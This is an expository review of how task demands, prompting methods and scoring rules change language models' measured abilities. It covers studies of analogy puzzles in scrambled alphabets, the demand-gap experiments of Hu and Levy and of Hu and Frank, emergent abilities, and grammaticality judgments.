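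Two-year-olds then fail at searches that require the same knowledge. In one task, a ball rolls down a ramp behind a screen with a row of doors and stops at a partly visible barrier. The child has to open the door that hides the ball. Children are unlikely to lose their understanding of solid objects between infancy and the age of two, and Keen (2003), in *Representation of Objects and Events*, suggests that differences in task demands may explain the discrepancy. Keen adds that the conflict raises questions about both sets of findings. The search task may hide what toddlers know, or longer looking may require less knowledge than psychologists had assumed.

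Researchers have since listed seven things that might make a toddler fail the door task. The child may not understand that this is a search, may not treat the visible part of the barrier as a clue, or may know where the ball is but fail to reach for the right place. A post on a psychology blog, *having solved question of monkeys* (2007), describes a variant in which the child watches the ball roll down, hit the wall and stop, and then the experimenter lowers a curtain with two doors in front of it. Toddlers still fail, though they have already seen where the ball is and don't need to reason about solid objects. Some other difficulty must therefore be enough to cause failure, so failure on the original task is weak evidence about whether toddlers can reason about solidity.

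### Demand and difficulty

Hu and Frank applied this reasoning to language models. They point out that psychologists have no precise definition of a task demand. Informally, it is something about a task that makes it challenging for reasons unrelated to the target capacity. In children, these challenges often involve memory, attention or holding back a response, but their counterparts in language models are unclear.

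Adding a demand to a test is different from making it more difficult. Hu and Frank's example is a test of arithmetic. Larger numbers make the test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Putting the same sum into a story about apples adds a demand, because the test-taker must also read the story and work out which sum it describes. The story might even make the problem easier if its content is familiar. A test with fewer demands therefore measures the intended ability more directly, but it isn't necessarily easier. Researchers can't tell from a change in the score alone whether they have altered the difficulty or the demands.

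Even in arithmetic, it can be hard to distinguish an auxiliary demand from the difficulty of the skill being tested. Multiplying two four-digit numbers in your head is harder than multiplying two one-digit numbers, but much of the extra difficulty comes from remembering intermediate results. A test of mental arithmetic can count that remembering as part of the skill. It is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to measure whether a pupil understands multiplication, so the pupil should be given a pencil to write the results down.

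### Two conditions

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, make the definition more exact, using the same question about "Every child has studied". Having to answer such a question is a demand because it degrades the model's performance. It is auxiliary because judging sentences on request is conceptually independent of the construct, the capacity to track grammaticality.

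The first condition is causal, so experiments can test it. It also means that whether a requirement counts as a demand depends on the system. Replying with "1" or "2" is a demand for a small base model that continues the worksheet instead of answering, but not for a model that never has trouble with the format. People are a poor guide to this because a requirement that is trivial for them may be hard for a model. The second condition depends on how researchers define the construct, so experiments alone cannot settle it.

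Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of "auxiliary factor", including task demands. Another is a limit on how much computation a model can do when it answers. They illustrate it with an experimental model that can refine its internal state over a variable number of steps before it produces a word. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The question was the same both times, so a researcher who allowed only a few steps would have underestimated the model.

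The remaining kind is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. A network can develop a general method for this and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier in training interfere with the method. Its accuracy rises once further training removes the memorised answers.

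This last case is less obviously an example of hidden competence. A teacher can hand over a pencil and a researcher can allow more steps, but a user can't remove interference by rewording the question. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and the network qualifies only if ideal conditions include changes to the network itself. Including such changes may suit a scientist who studies how the network works, but it would be odd to tell a user that the network can add.

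Millière and Rathkopf's main complaint is that researchers who study language models almost always apply the distinction between competence and performance only to successes. Psychologists apply it to failures too. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who panics performs badly despite having it. When a language model does well, researchers ask whether it really has the capacity, but when it does badly, they tend to conclude that it doesn't. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to attribute human qualities to machines, but they consider it a bias if nobody justifies it.

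Checking a model's successes more carefully than its failures may be justified, because its training data can contain the test items, so memorization is often a possible explanation for a success. But this doesn't justify leaving failures unchecked.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 university students puzzles such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to?" Most people answer i j k m. The puzzles used six kinds of change, including replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter, repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and sorting. Harder puzzles added a further change, such as doubling each letter in the second string or reversing its order. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students'. Webb and colleagues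 concluded that the most sophisticated models may already be able to reason by analogy without direct training on such problems.

Hodel and West replied in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data, and they retested it with a fictional alphabet that began x y l k w. Wu and colleagues had set out the logic of such "counterfactual" tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). A model with a general procedure should do about as well under unusual conditions as under the usual ones, while a model whose procedure is tailored to the usual conditions should do worse when they change.

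Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, made seven alphabets of each kind, and also used alphabets of non-letter symbols. They gave 14 puzzles to each of 263 people. On puzzles without added twists, people got 75.4% right across all the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8% and the later GPT-4 45.2%. People did about as well in unfamiliar alphabets as in the normal one, but the models did much worse in the unfamiliar ones. With three twists, scores were low for both people (26.0%) and GPT-4 (19.5%).

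Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the alphabets by asking which letter comes after or before a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and named the previous one correctly at least 97% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lack the robustness of human analogy-making.

In response, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that models do badly on these puzzles because solving them requires converting letters to positions, which takes precise counting, a known weakness of language models. For example, Hodel and West's alphabet has all 26 letters, starting with x y l k w b f z t n and ending with p d i c s e. If b f z t changes to b f z n, what does p d i c change to? The letter t is in position 9 and n is in position 10, so the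 last letter has moved up by one. The letter c is in position 24, so its replacement is s, in position 25, and the answer is p d i s.

The relevant letters in the puzzles were either one or two places apart. GPT-4 got 21.7% right. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people. It used code only to find the letters' positions, and did so without being told to. When told not to run code, this version got 22.5% right, so the improvement came from the code, not from another difference between the versions. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also helped, but less. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly identified the interval between two letters only 10.8% of the time.

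In the 2024 preprint by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 with code did as well as people but solved only 70 of 120 puzzles (58%). It failed all 20 puzzles about repairing a sequence and 14 of the 20 about sorting, but solved 80% of the rest. Many of the errors followed a valid rule that the researchers hadn't intended, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the string. Nine of the other errors support the counting explanation. They came from ten puzzles that extended a sequence by a jump of two places. In those nine, GPT-4 assumed the jump was one place instead of using code to find its size. It used code on the tenth puzzle and got the answer right.

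### Is counting part of analogy?

Lewis and Mitchell deny that solving the puzzles requires knowing the letters' positions. To solve the one above, a person doesn't need to know that b is the 6th letter and p the 21st. They only need to understand what a successor is and apply the idea to a new alphabet, which is what the changed alphabet was meant to test. Mitchell had helped Douglas Hofstadter develop these puzzles, and both had wanted to keep arithmetic out of them. Code also turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar pattern of numbers. Webb and colleagues reply that this is what analogy is for, since people also solve unfamiliar problems by mapping them onto familiar ones.

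Both sets of results can be right. GPT-4 could say which letter comes next, but not how far apart two letters are. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, so the comparison is rough. To solve the puzzle, a model has to recognise that n is the letter after t, and then name the letter after c. GPT-4 could probably do the second step, so its trouble may have been in recognising the relation.

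Whether finding the interval between letters is an auxiliary demand depends on what "analogical reasoning" means. If it means applying an already identified relation to new material, then finding the interval only prepares the input, as Webb and colleagues maintain, and the code removed an auxiliary demand. If it also includes discovering the shared relation in unfamiliar material, then the code did part of the reasoning that the puzzle was supposed to test, and GPT-4's failure without the code is evidence of a real limitation.

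Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues. They argue that even people who don't number the letters have to keep track of how many times to step forward or back. This may not hinder people, especially if they can look at the alphabet again, but it is a serious problem for a model that can't count reliably. The argument is persuasive for puzzles with a gap of two, but weaker when the letters are next to each other, because there is only one step to track.

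The experiments give good evidence for the first condition, that locating letters degrades GPT-4's performance. The remaining disagreement is about conceptual independence, and another accuracy score would not resolve it. It would help more if each side defined analogical reasoning before seeing the results. The definition shouldn't require a solver to reason the way humans do. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one can't be general. For example, writing code to find a letter is an unusual strategy for a person, but it works for any alphabet.

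Newer models have changed the results, but the question remains. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five models on the scrambled-alphabet puzzles and describe no code tool in their set-up. With reasoning effort set to high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 99.17% right at an interval of one and 97.33% at an interval of two. People in the earlier study scored 51.5% at an interval of two. GPT-5.4 leaves hardly any failure to explain, although this particular alphabet has been public since 2023.

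Zhipu's GLM-5.3 fell from 58.67% to 29.50% as the interval grew, which is roughly what we would expect if it had trouble counting. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, from 64.33% to 62.67%, but it repaired only 3% of the broken sequences at the larger interval. Trouble with counting doesn't obviously explain that pattern.

### "It was only a demand"

Every test requires something besides the target capacity, so anyone who wants to defend a model can blame any failure on one of those other requirements. If this excuse is always available, no failure can count as evidence that the model lacks the capacity.

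Another result from Lewis and Mitchell illustrates the danger. Webb and colleagues had also used grids of digits in which the solver fills in a missing cell, always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put the gap in a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's was 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the altered ones. GPT-4 could still locate the gap in all nine tries. Trouble with counting letters cannot explain this drop. A defender of GPT-4 could propose that models have difficulty filling a gap in the middle of a text. This may be true, but it is a new hypothesis and needs fresh data, as Cronbach and Meehl insisted for any theory revised after a failure.

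A demand hypothesis is testable if it names the demand and predicts what will happen when a researcher changes that demand but leaves the rest of the test alone. Removing the demand should raise the score, and making it heavier should lower the score. Infants of 8 or 9 months, for example, often look for a toy in its old hiding place even after watching someone move it to a new one. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* reports that they do worse as the delay before they can search gets longer. That suggests that memory contributes to the error, since an infant with no idea that hidden objects stay put should do badly at any delay. (A fragile grasp of where the toy is might also fade with time, so the result isn't conclusive.)

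The hypothesis should also predict that the model struggles when the demand is tested by itself, and it should predict how other models perform. Hu and Frank reason that if weak models lack a capacity, they should do equally badly however a researcher measures it. If demands are masking the capacity, the difference in score between a lower-demand and a higher-demand method (the demand gap) should be larger in weaker models. They designed their experiments to check this.

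The counting hypothesis met these standards fairly well. Webb and colleagues named the demand, measured it separately, removed it by letting the model run code, and found that the failure returned when they forbade code. But they did not try code on the symbol alphabets, and counting does not account well for the errors in repairing and sorting sequences.

A defender also has to say what result would change their mind. If researchers remove the demand that the defender named, confirm that the model can handle the instructions and the format, and find that it still fails, that is evidence that the model lacks the capacity. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers may have missed some other demand, but each further excuse of this kind deserves less credit than the last. Sceptics should also say what would change their minds. They can explain away any success by saying that the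 model only memorised the answers, unless they also predict that it will do worse on new items. Hodel and West made such a prediction, so their challenge was worth answering.

### What a model could do if it tried

Philosophers have long discussed what it means for a person to be able to do something they are not doing. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply that literature to models. They propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried" (their quotation marks), and they spend much of the paper making this idea precise for machine learning.

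This works well for some demands. A base model that responds to a grammar question by writing three more questions has not tried to answer it in any useful sense, so its failure is not evidence that it lacks the capability. The word "reliably" also keeps a lucky answer from counting as a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a similar view of failures, defining a capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items and calling a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

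The proposal does less to settle the dispute about analogies. GPT-4 did try, in any ordinary sense, to solve the scrambled puzzles, and without code it failed almost four times out of five, so it lacked the capability to solve them unaided. Whether it also lacked the capability to reason by analogy depends on what reasoning by analogy includes, which the proposal does not specify.

It also matters what tools a model may use. When it could run code, GPT-4 solved 19 of the 20 successor puzzles in the 2024 preprint. Both sides could accept that GPT-4 can solve successor puzzles in a scrambled alphabet when it can run code. That claim is much narrower than the one they were arguing about, but it specifies the task and the conditions, so other researchers can test it.

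## How much does the method change what a model appears to know?

Two methods of testing the same capacity can give very different scores. GPT-4, for example, failed most analogies in a scrambled alphabet but solved many of them once it could run code. To measure how large these differences usually are, researchers test the same models on the same items in two ways and compare the results. Hu and Levy, who wrote the question about "Every child has studied", ran the first systematic comparison of this kind for knowledge of language.

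### One measurement and three prompts

Hu and Levy tested six models. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The other three were OpenAI models. One was a GPT-3 model that was essentially a plain text predictor, and the other two were GPT-3.5 models with further training.

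Each experiment used one direct measurement and three metalinguistic prompts. For the unfinished sentence "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", the direct method measures the probability of "wings" as the next word. The simplest prompt puts a question before the sentence, about which word is most likely to come next, and the probability of "wings" is again measured right after "large". Another prompt turns the question into an instruction and first tells the model that it is a helpful writing assistant. The most complex prompt gives the unfinished sentence, then a question about the best next word, and the probability of "wings" is measured only after "Answer:". A model could score well on the two simpler prompts by ignoring the request and continuing the sentence, whereas in the most complex prompt the question separates the sentence from the answer.

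The four experiments moved step by step away from what a language model does anyway:

1. Word prediction. The score was the log probability of the true last word, in 384 simple factual sentences and 222 openings of news articles that were too recent to be in the training data.
2. Word comparison. The model had to prefer the plausible ending in 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
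3. Sentence judgment. The prompts showed one sentence at a time and asked whether it was good English, yes or no. The 735 pairs covered many points of grammar.
4. Sentence comparison. The prompts showed both sentences of a pair and asked which was better, 1 or 2.

Hu and Levy scored every prompt by the probabilities the model assigned to fixed answers, not by free text, so any difference between the methods came from the question rather than the form of the reply.

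### Asking usually lowered the score

The direct method nearly always gave the best result. But the smallest Flan-T5 predicted words best when it received an instruction, and the complex prompt worked relatively well for the largest Flan-T5 in word prediction and for the GPT-3.5 models in word comparison.

Prompts that showed both sentences of a pair worked better than prompts that showed only one, at least for models that scored above chance. Part of the reason may be how the single judgments were scored. Suppose a model favours "Yes" over "No" after every sentence, but more strongly after grammatical ones. Its probabilities reflect the difference, but it scores 50%, the same as chance, because it gets every grammatical sentence right and every ungrammatical one wrong. The direct method avoids this problem because it always compares two sentences. A yes-or-no question also requires a cut-off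 between good and bad sentences, which isn't needed when the prompt shows the pair. The direct method still did better in most cases.

Hu and Levy also tested whether the methods agreed on individual items, by correlating how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other under direct measurement and under prompting. The correlation was sometimes high, but it generally fell as the prompt grew more complex and as the task moved further from word prediction. A prompt far from next-word prediction is therefore a poor guide to the model's probabilities, even if it produces accurate answers.

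A small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese gave a different result. On sentence comparison, one of the GPT-3.5 models scored about 60% by direct measurement and 80% with the prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may score a Chinese sentence less accurately on its own than after other Chinese text, which the prompts supplied. If so, reading a sentence without context was itself a demand, which the prompts happened to remove.

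They conclude that failing a metalinguistic prompt does not conclusively show that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They also suggest treating the information in a model's sentence probabilities as its competence and its responses to prompts as its performance. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites their result as the reason for measuring token probabilities instead of asking for judgments. But direct measurement isn't always possible. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) studies sentences in which "he" could mean either John or Bill. The probability of "he" is the same on both readings, so researchers have to ask the model to learn which one it prefers.

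The experiments show that asking a model a question lowers its scores, but they don't show how. Weak models may be answering a different question from the one in the prompt. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found signs of this in the n-back task, in which the test-taker sees a series of items and reports whether each matches the one *n* places earlier. Weak models made errors consistent with a different value of *n*, even after detailed instructions and demonstrations. Intermediate models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start on the right task and drift to another as errors accumulated. Strong models stayed on the right task and scored about 85% even at *n* = 10. The low scores therefore partly reflected whether the model had understood the instructions, not just its working memory.

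### Do weaker models lose more?

Hu and Frank predicted that weaker models would have a larger demand gap, and tested this on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models came from five families: Pythia (five sizes), OLMo (two), Gemma (two), Llama-2 (three) and Mistral (one).

They studied two contrasts in two domains each. In the first contrast, production was the higher-demand method and forced choice the lower-demand one:

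- For analogical reasoning they used the digit grids of Webb and colleagues, whose rows and columns follow a rule that the solver has to work out.
- For reflective reasoning they used problems with a tempting wrong answer. A chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat seems to cost $3, but it costs $1.50.

The other contrast set a metalinguistic prompt against direct measurement:

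- For word prediction, the models had to predict the last word of a passage that makes sense only if the reader has followed all of it.
- For grammaticality, they had to prefer the better sentence of a pair, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" over "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

To compare the gap across models of very different ability, Hu and Frank measured it in log odds. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. If p₁ is the score under the lower-demand method and p₂ the score under the higher-demand method, then

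demand gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. A gap of zero means equal scores, and a negative gap means that the supposedly more demanding method gave the better result. The table works through two invented cases.

| Model | Lower-demand score | Higher-demand score | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, small | 75% | 30% | 45 | 7.0 | 1.95 |
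| Case A, large | 95% | 90% | 5 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Case B, small | 60% | 50% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Case B, large | 98% | 95% | 3 | 2.6 | 0.95 |

In case A the gap shrinks on either scale. In case B it shrinks from 10 points to 3 but more than doubles in log odds, because the demand increases the large model's errors by a greater proportion. Per hundred items, the small model's errors rise from 40 to 50, or 1.25 times as many, while the large model's rise from 2 to 5, or 2.5 times as many.

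Both scales are valid. Percentage points show how many more answers will fail, while log odds allow for the fact that two scores near 100% cannot be far apart in points. But a claim that the gap shrinks with model size means little unless the scale is known, and it is much safer when it holds on both. Log odds become unstable near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 items, one more correct answer moves the log odds by 0.04 at a score of 50% and by 0.70 at a score of 98%. At a score of zero they are infinite, and Hu and Frank had to leave one such value, the smallest Pythia model's result on reflective reasoning, out of their plot.

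For word prediction, which isn't scored as right or wrong, the gap is the difference between two log probabilities. A gap of 0.69 means the model gives the true word twice as much probability under direct measurement as under the other method.

### The regression and its results

To test whether the gap depends on size, Hu and Frank fitted a regression, an equation that predicts the outcome from several factors at once. For the three domains with right and wrong answers it amounts to

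log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × size + b₂ × method + b₃ × (size × method) + adjustments for the model family

The variable "method" is 0 for the lower-demand method and 1 for the higher-demand one, so b₁ is the benefit of size under the lower-demand method, and b₂ is the effect of the demand on a hypothetical model of size zero. The interaction, b₃, tests the hypothesis. The gap for a model of a given size is −(b₂ + b₃ × size), so a positive b₃ means that the gap shrinks as models grow. The adjustments allow each family its own starting level, benefit from size and demand gap. The analysis of word prediction used the same equation, with the log probability of the final word in place of the log odds.

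| Domain | Methods (higher / lower demand) | Score from pure guessing (higher / lower demand) | Interaction of size and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | production / forced choice | near 0% / 12.5% if there are eight options | z = 2.63, p = .009 |
| Reflective reasoning | production / forced choice | near 0% / 50% | not significant |
| Word prediction | prompt / direct | no guessing score, since the measure is a log probability | t = 7.65, p = .005 |
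| Grammaticality | prompt / direct | 50% / 50% | z = 2.00, p = .046 |

(The z and t values divide the estimated interaction by its uncertainty. The p value is the probability of so large a value if the true interaction were zero.)

Three of the four domains support the prediction, but unevenly. Researchers running four tests often require a p value below .0125 (.05 / 4) as a safeguard, and the result for grammaticality would not meet that threshold.

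Reflective reasoning failed because the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they gave a much higher probability to other, odd answers. A small model could therefore choose correctly between $1.50 and $3 while assigning both a low probability, which is hard to call reflection.

The Pythia models also departed from the pattern, with a gap that was roughly the same at every size for both kinds of reasoning and for grammaticality. On grammaticality, the gap also barely differed between the two OLMo models, and neither family did appreciably better than chance when prompted. Hu and Frank speculate that the amount of training data explains the Pythia results, since those models were trained on 207 billion tokens and the OLMo, Gemma and Llama-2 models on between 2 and 6 trillion, but this would not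 explain the OLMo result.

The exceptions matter more than their number suggests. Hu and Frank tested one size of Mistral and two each of OLMo and Gemma, so only Pythia and Llama-2 could show a trend across three or more sizes. The trend appeared in one of these families but mostly not in the other. Hu and Frank also used only one prompt per metalinguistic task, though Hu and Levy had found similar results with three.

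In the other half of the study, Hu and Frank avoided differences between models by testing ten versions of a single model, OLMo 7B, saved at different points in its training. They tested only analogical reasoning and word prediction, because even the finished model did poorly under the higher-demand methods in the other two domains. In both cases, the lower-demand method gave better results earlier in training, and the interactions were significant (z = 2.64, p = .008 for analogies; t = 24.41, p < .0001 for words). In word prediction, the direct score quickly levelled off at a high value while the prompted score kept rising. A researcher who used only prompts would have concluded that the model was still learning to predict words, when most of the remaining improvement was in its ability to do so on request.

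### What guessing alone would produce

Guessing is a simpler explanation for part of this. A model can get a forced-choice question right by luck, but it can hardly do so when it has to produce the answer. Webb and colleagues put chance close to zero when the solver has to generate the answer to a digit grid. This difference in chance scores could produce a shrinking gap by itself.

Suppose that demands play no role at all. A model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and gets these right by either method. On the rest it produces something wrong, or picks at random among *m* options. Then

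production score = k

forced-choice score = k + (1 − k) / m

demand gap = ln[1 + 1 / (k × (m − 1))]

The gap in log odds falls as *k*, the share of answers the model knows, rises, for any number of options. The grids imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture test whose standard problems have eight options. With eight options, a model that knows 5% of the answers scores 5% in production and 17% in forced choice, a gap of 1.35. At 50% knowledge, the scores are 50% and 56%, a gap of 0.25, and at 90% they are 90% and 91%, a gap of 0.15. The gap is larger with two options, reaching 3.04 at 5% knowledge. Hu and Frank predicted this pattern from task demands, but here it comes from lucky guesses.

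Hu and Frank's regression has no term for guessing. One way to correct for it is to estimate *k* from the forced-choice score by subtracting 1/m and dividing by 1 − 1/m. In case A of the earlier table, with eight options, 75% becomes 71% and 95% becomes 94%. The correction reduces the gaps from 1.95 and 0.75 to 1.76 and 0.61, so guessing does not explain the shrinkage in that case. The correction matters most when production is near zero, as it often is for small models. It is only approximate, because a model that can rule out half the options guesses correctly more often than the formula assumes.

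The training results give some evidence against the idea that lucky guesses alone explain the difference between the methods. If they did, each percentage point gained in production would come with only seven eighths of a point in forced choice with eight options, so production would improve faster. But on the digit grids, Hu and Frank found that production improved more slowly than forced choice early in training. Forced choice seems to have detected something that the model had learned but could not yet produce.

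The other contrast is more convincing because guessing cannot favour either method. On grammaticality, chance is 50% under both methods, and the prompts appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "1" would also score 50%. Word prediction has no guessing floor, and it gave the strongest result in both halves of the study. Reflective reasoning cannot help show whether guessing explains the gap between methods. Its forced choice had the highest floor, but guessing would make the gap shrink with model size only if larger models knew more, and on this task they did not improve.

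For these models, the drop in performance from having to answer a question about language does seem to have shrunk with size and training. The gap between production and forced choice plausibly shrank too, but guessing accounts for some unknown part of the measured change.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The method can also change the size at which a model seems to acquire an ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring rule.

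Their central argument takes one line of mathematics. Let *p* be the probability that a model gets a single token right, and suppose the answer has L tokens, all of which must be correct. If the errors are independent, which is a simplification, then

P(whole answer correct) = p^L

Suppose *p*, the probability of getting each token right, improves steadily with model size, from 50% to 80% to 95%. For a five-token answer, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The smallest model seems unable to do the task, although it gets half the tokens right. Counting wrong tokens instead gives 2.5, then 1, then 0.25 per answer, and the jump largely disappears.

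Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly where accuracy had jumped. They also added test items, because an accuracy of 0.1% is indistinguishable from zero on a small test, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option of a multiple-choice question.

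Hu and Frank add another cause by changing what the model must do to answer, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues change how a researcher scores the answer. A model may have an ability long before it can handle the question or produce the whole answer, and a high-demand test would reveal the ability only at that later point. Hu and Frank therefore suggest that the scale at which an ability appears depends on both the evaluation and how well the model handles its demands.

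The two accounts overlap in the digit grids. A model that gets each of three digits right 60% of the time, independently, gets the whole answer right only 22% of the time. Forced choice can detect such partial knowledge, but it can also create its own jumps. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.40 while a wrong option stays at 0.35, the item's score goes from 0 to 0 to 1. A lower-demand method can therefore show an ability earlier without showing that it grew gradually.

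Measurement probably does not explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that continuous scores smooth some jumps but not others. For instance, models that differ only in their random starting point sometimes split into two groups with different levels of performance.

### The gap in newer models

Hu and Levy tested models from 2022 or earlier, and Hu and Frank tested base models from 2024 or earlier. Most people now use larger models with extensive training in following instructions, so the demand of answering a question should affect these models' performance less.

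Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared judging with generating in 14 instruction-tuned models. One task relies on the fact that people say "the sun" rather than "a sun" when everyone knows there is only one. As a speaker, the model had to fill a gap in a short German story with one of two given words. As a listener, it had to judge whether a finished sentence was appropriate. Guessing would be right about half the time in both roles, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Many open-weight models did much better as listeners than as speakers, by 56 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen-3-14B and 39 for the smaller Qwen-3-8B. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both roles, while GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every gap correctly and were somewhat worse as listeners.

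Some of the study's differences are less informative than others. In another task, models received questions that contained a false assumption. Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its own answers to one set of questions, but scored just over 30% when it judged whether an answer had rejected it. The judge chose among three labels, so random guessing would have scored about the same. Even a strong model can fail because of format alone. In a deduction task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge because the scoring program could read only 5% of its outputs.

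Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated Hu and Levy's design and found nearly the reverse of their result. Cho tested scalar implicature, the inference from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent", using 6,000 sets of sentences. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Flan-T5 and Qwen2 with no more than 7 billion parameters. They scored lower under direct measurement than under prompting in almost every case, and the Qwen2 models went from very low scores to nearly perfect ones on some prompts.

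Hu and Frank's results would predict the opposite for models this small, but the experiment's design could explain the difference. The direct method compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent" as continuations of "The movie is good". The first sentence, the target, is longer, and few writers would follow praise with it even if they meant it. In the prompts that showed both sentences, the implicature was always option 1, so a bias towards that number would also produce near-perfect scores. Cho reasonably concludes that neither method is consistently better, but the size of the reversal is hard to interpret.

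*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) reports a larger test of grammaticality, with 1,048 pairs of sentences, eight prompts, and 21 open models, both base and instruction-tuned, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters scored better by direct measurement than when asked, while those with 70 billion or more scored better when asked.

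Their regression, which has the same form as Hu and Frank's but uses the natural logarithm of size, shows that the change came mainly from better performance under prompting. The coefficient for size under direct measurement was only 0.03, so measured knowledge hardly grew. Prompting subtracted 0.58 from the log odds but added 0.22 for each unit of log size. With size in billions of parameters, these coefficients put the demand gap at about 0.49 for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, −0.36 at 70 billion and −0.75 at 405 billion. The fitted gap crosses zero near 14 billion, well below the 70 billion at which the observed gap changed sign, so the regression is only a rough summary. Its direction still agrees with Hu and Frank's prediction, over a wider range of sizes.

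The negative gap counts against the idea that prompting only adds task demands to direct measurement. If that were so, greater ability could shrink the gap to zero but not below zero. Either direct measurement has demands of its own, or the question lets a large model use something that its sentence probabilities do not contain.

Song and colleagues found evidence that the methods measure different things. Both gave high accuracy, but their agreement was low. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from each method's overall pattern of answers, was around 0.25. If two methods each got 90% of the items right and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the items. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%.

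They then tested whether a model's prompted answers reflect its own probabilities. If so, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random seed. They did not, even when the analysis included only models with at least 70 billion parameters. A large model may answer questions about grammar partly from what it has read about grammar, rather than from the patterns it uses to write. In that case the two methods measure different capacities, and the difference between their scores is not strictly a demand gap. Linguists who disagree about which method properly tests grammatical knowledge may then be disagreeing about which capacity to call grammatical knowledge.

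## Can a method with fewer demands mislead?

Removing demands from a test can raise a model's score either because the model had the capacity all along or because the new test no longer requires it. After one team asked models about grammar and another measured the models' probabilities, linguists argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about which explanation was right.

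### Eighty sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were an early version of ChatGPT and two further-trained versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3. The 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covered eight points of grammar, such as adjective order and centre embedding, where clauses nest inside each other ("The dog that the man who I know bought ran away"). Each model judged every sentence ten times.

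The models were right 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they answered yes 74.7% of the time. Davinci3 said yes to 89.1% of the questions and scored 55.6%, which implies that it got about 95% of the grammatical sentences right but only 17% of the ungrammatical ones. The answers were also unstable. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence contradicted its more common answer. Eighty native speakers who answered the same question were far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became steadier with repetition.

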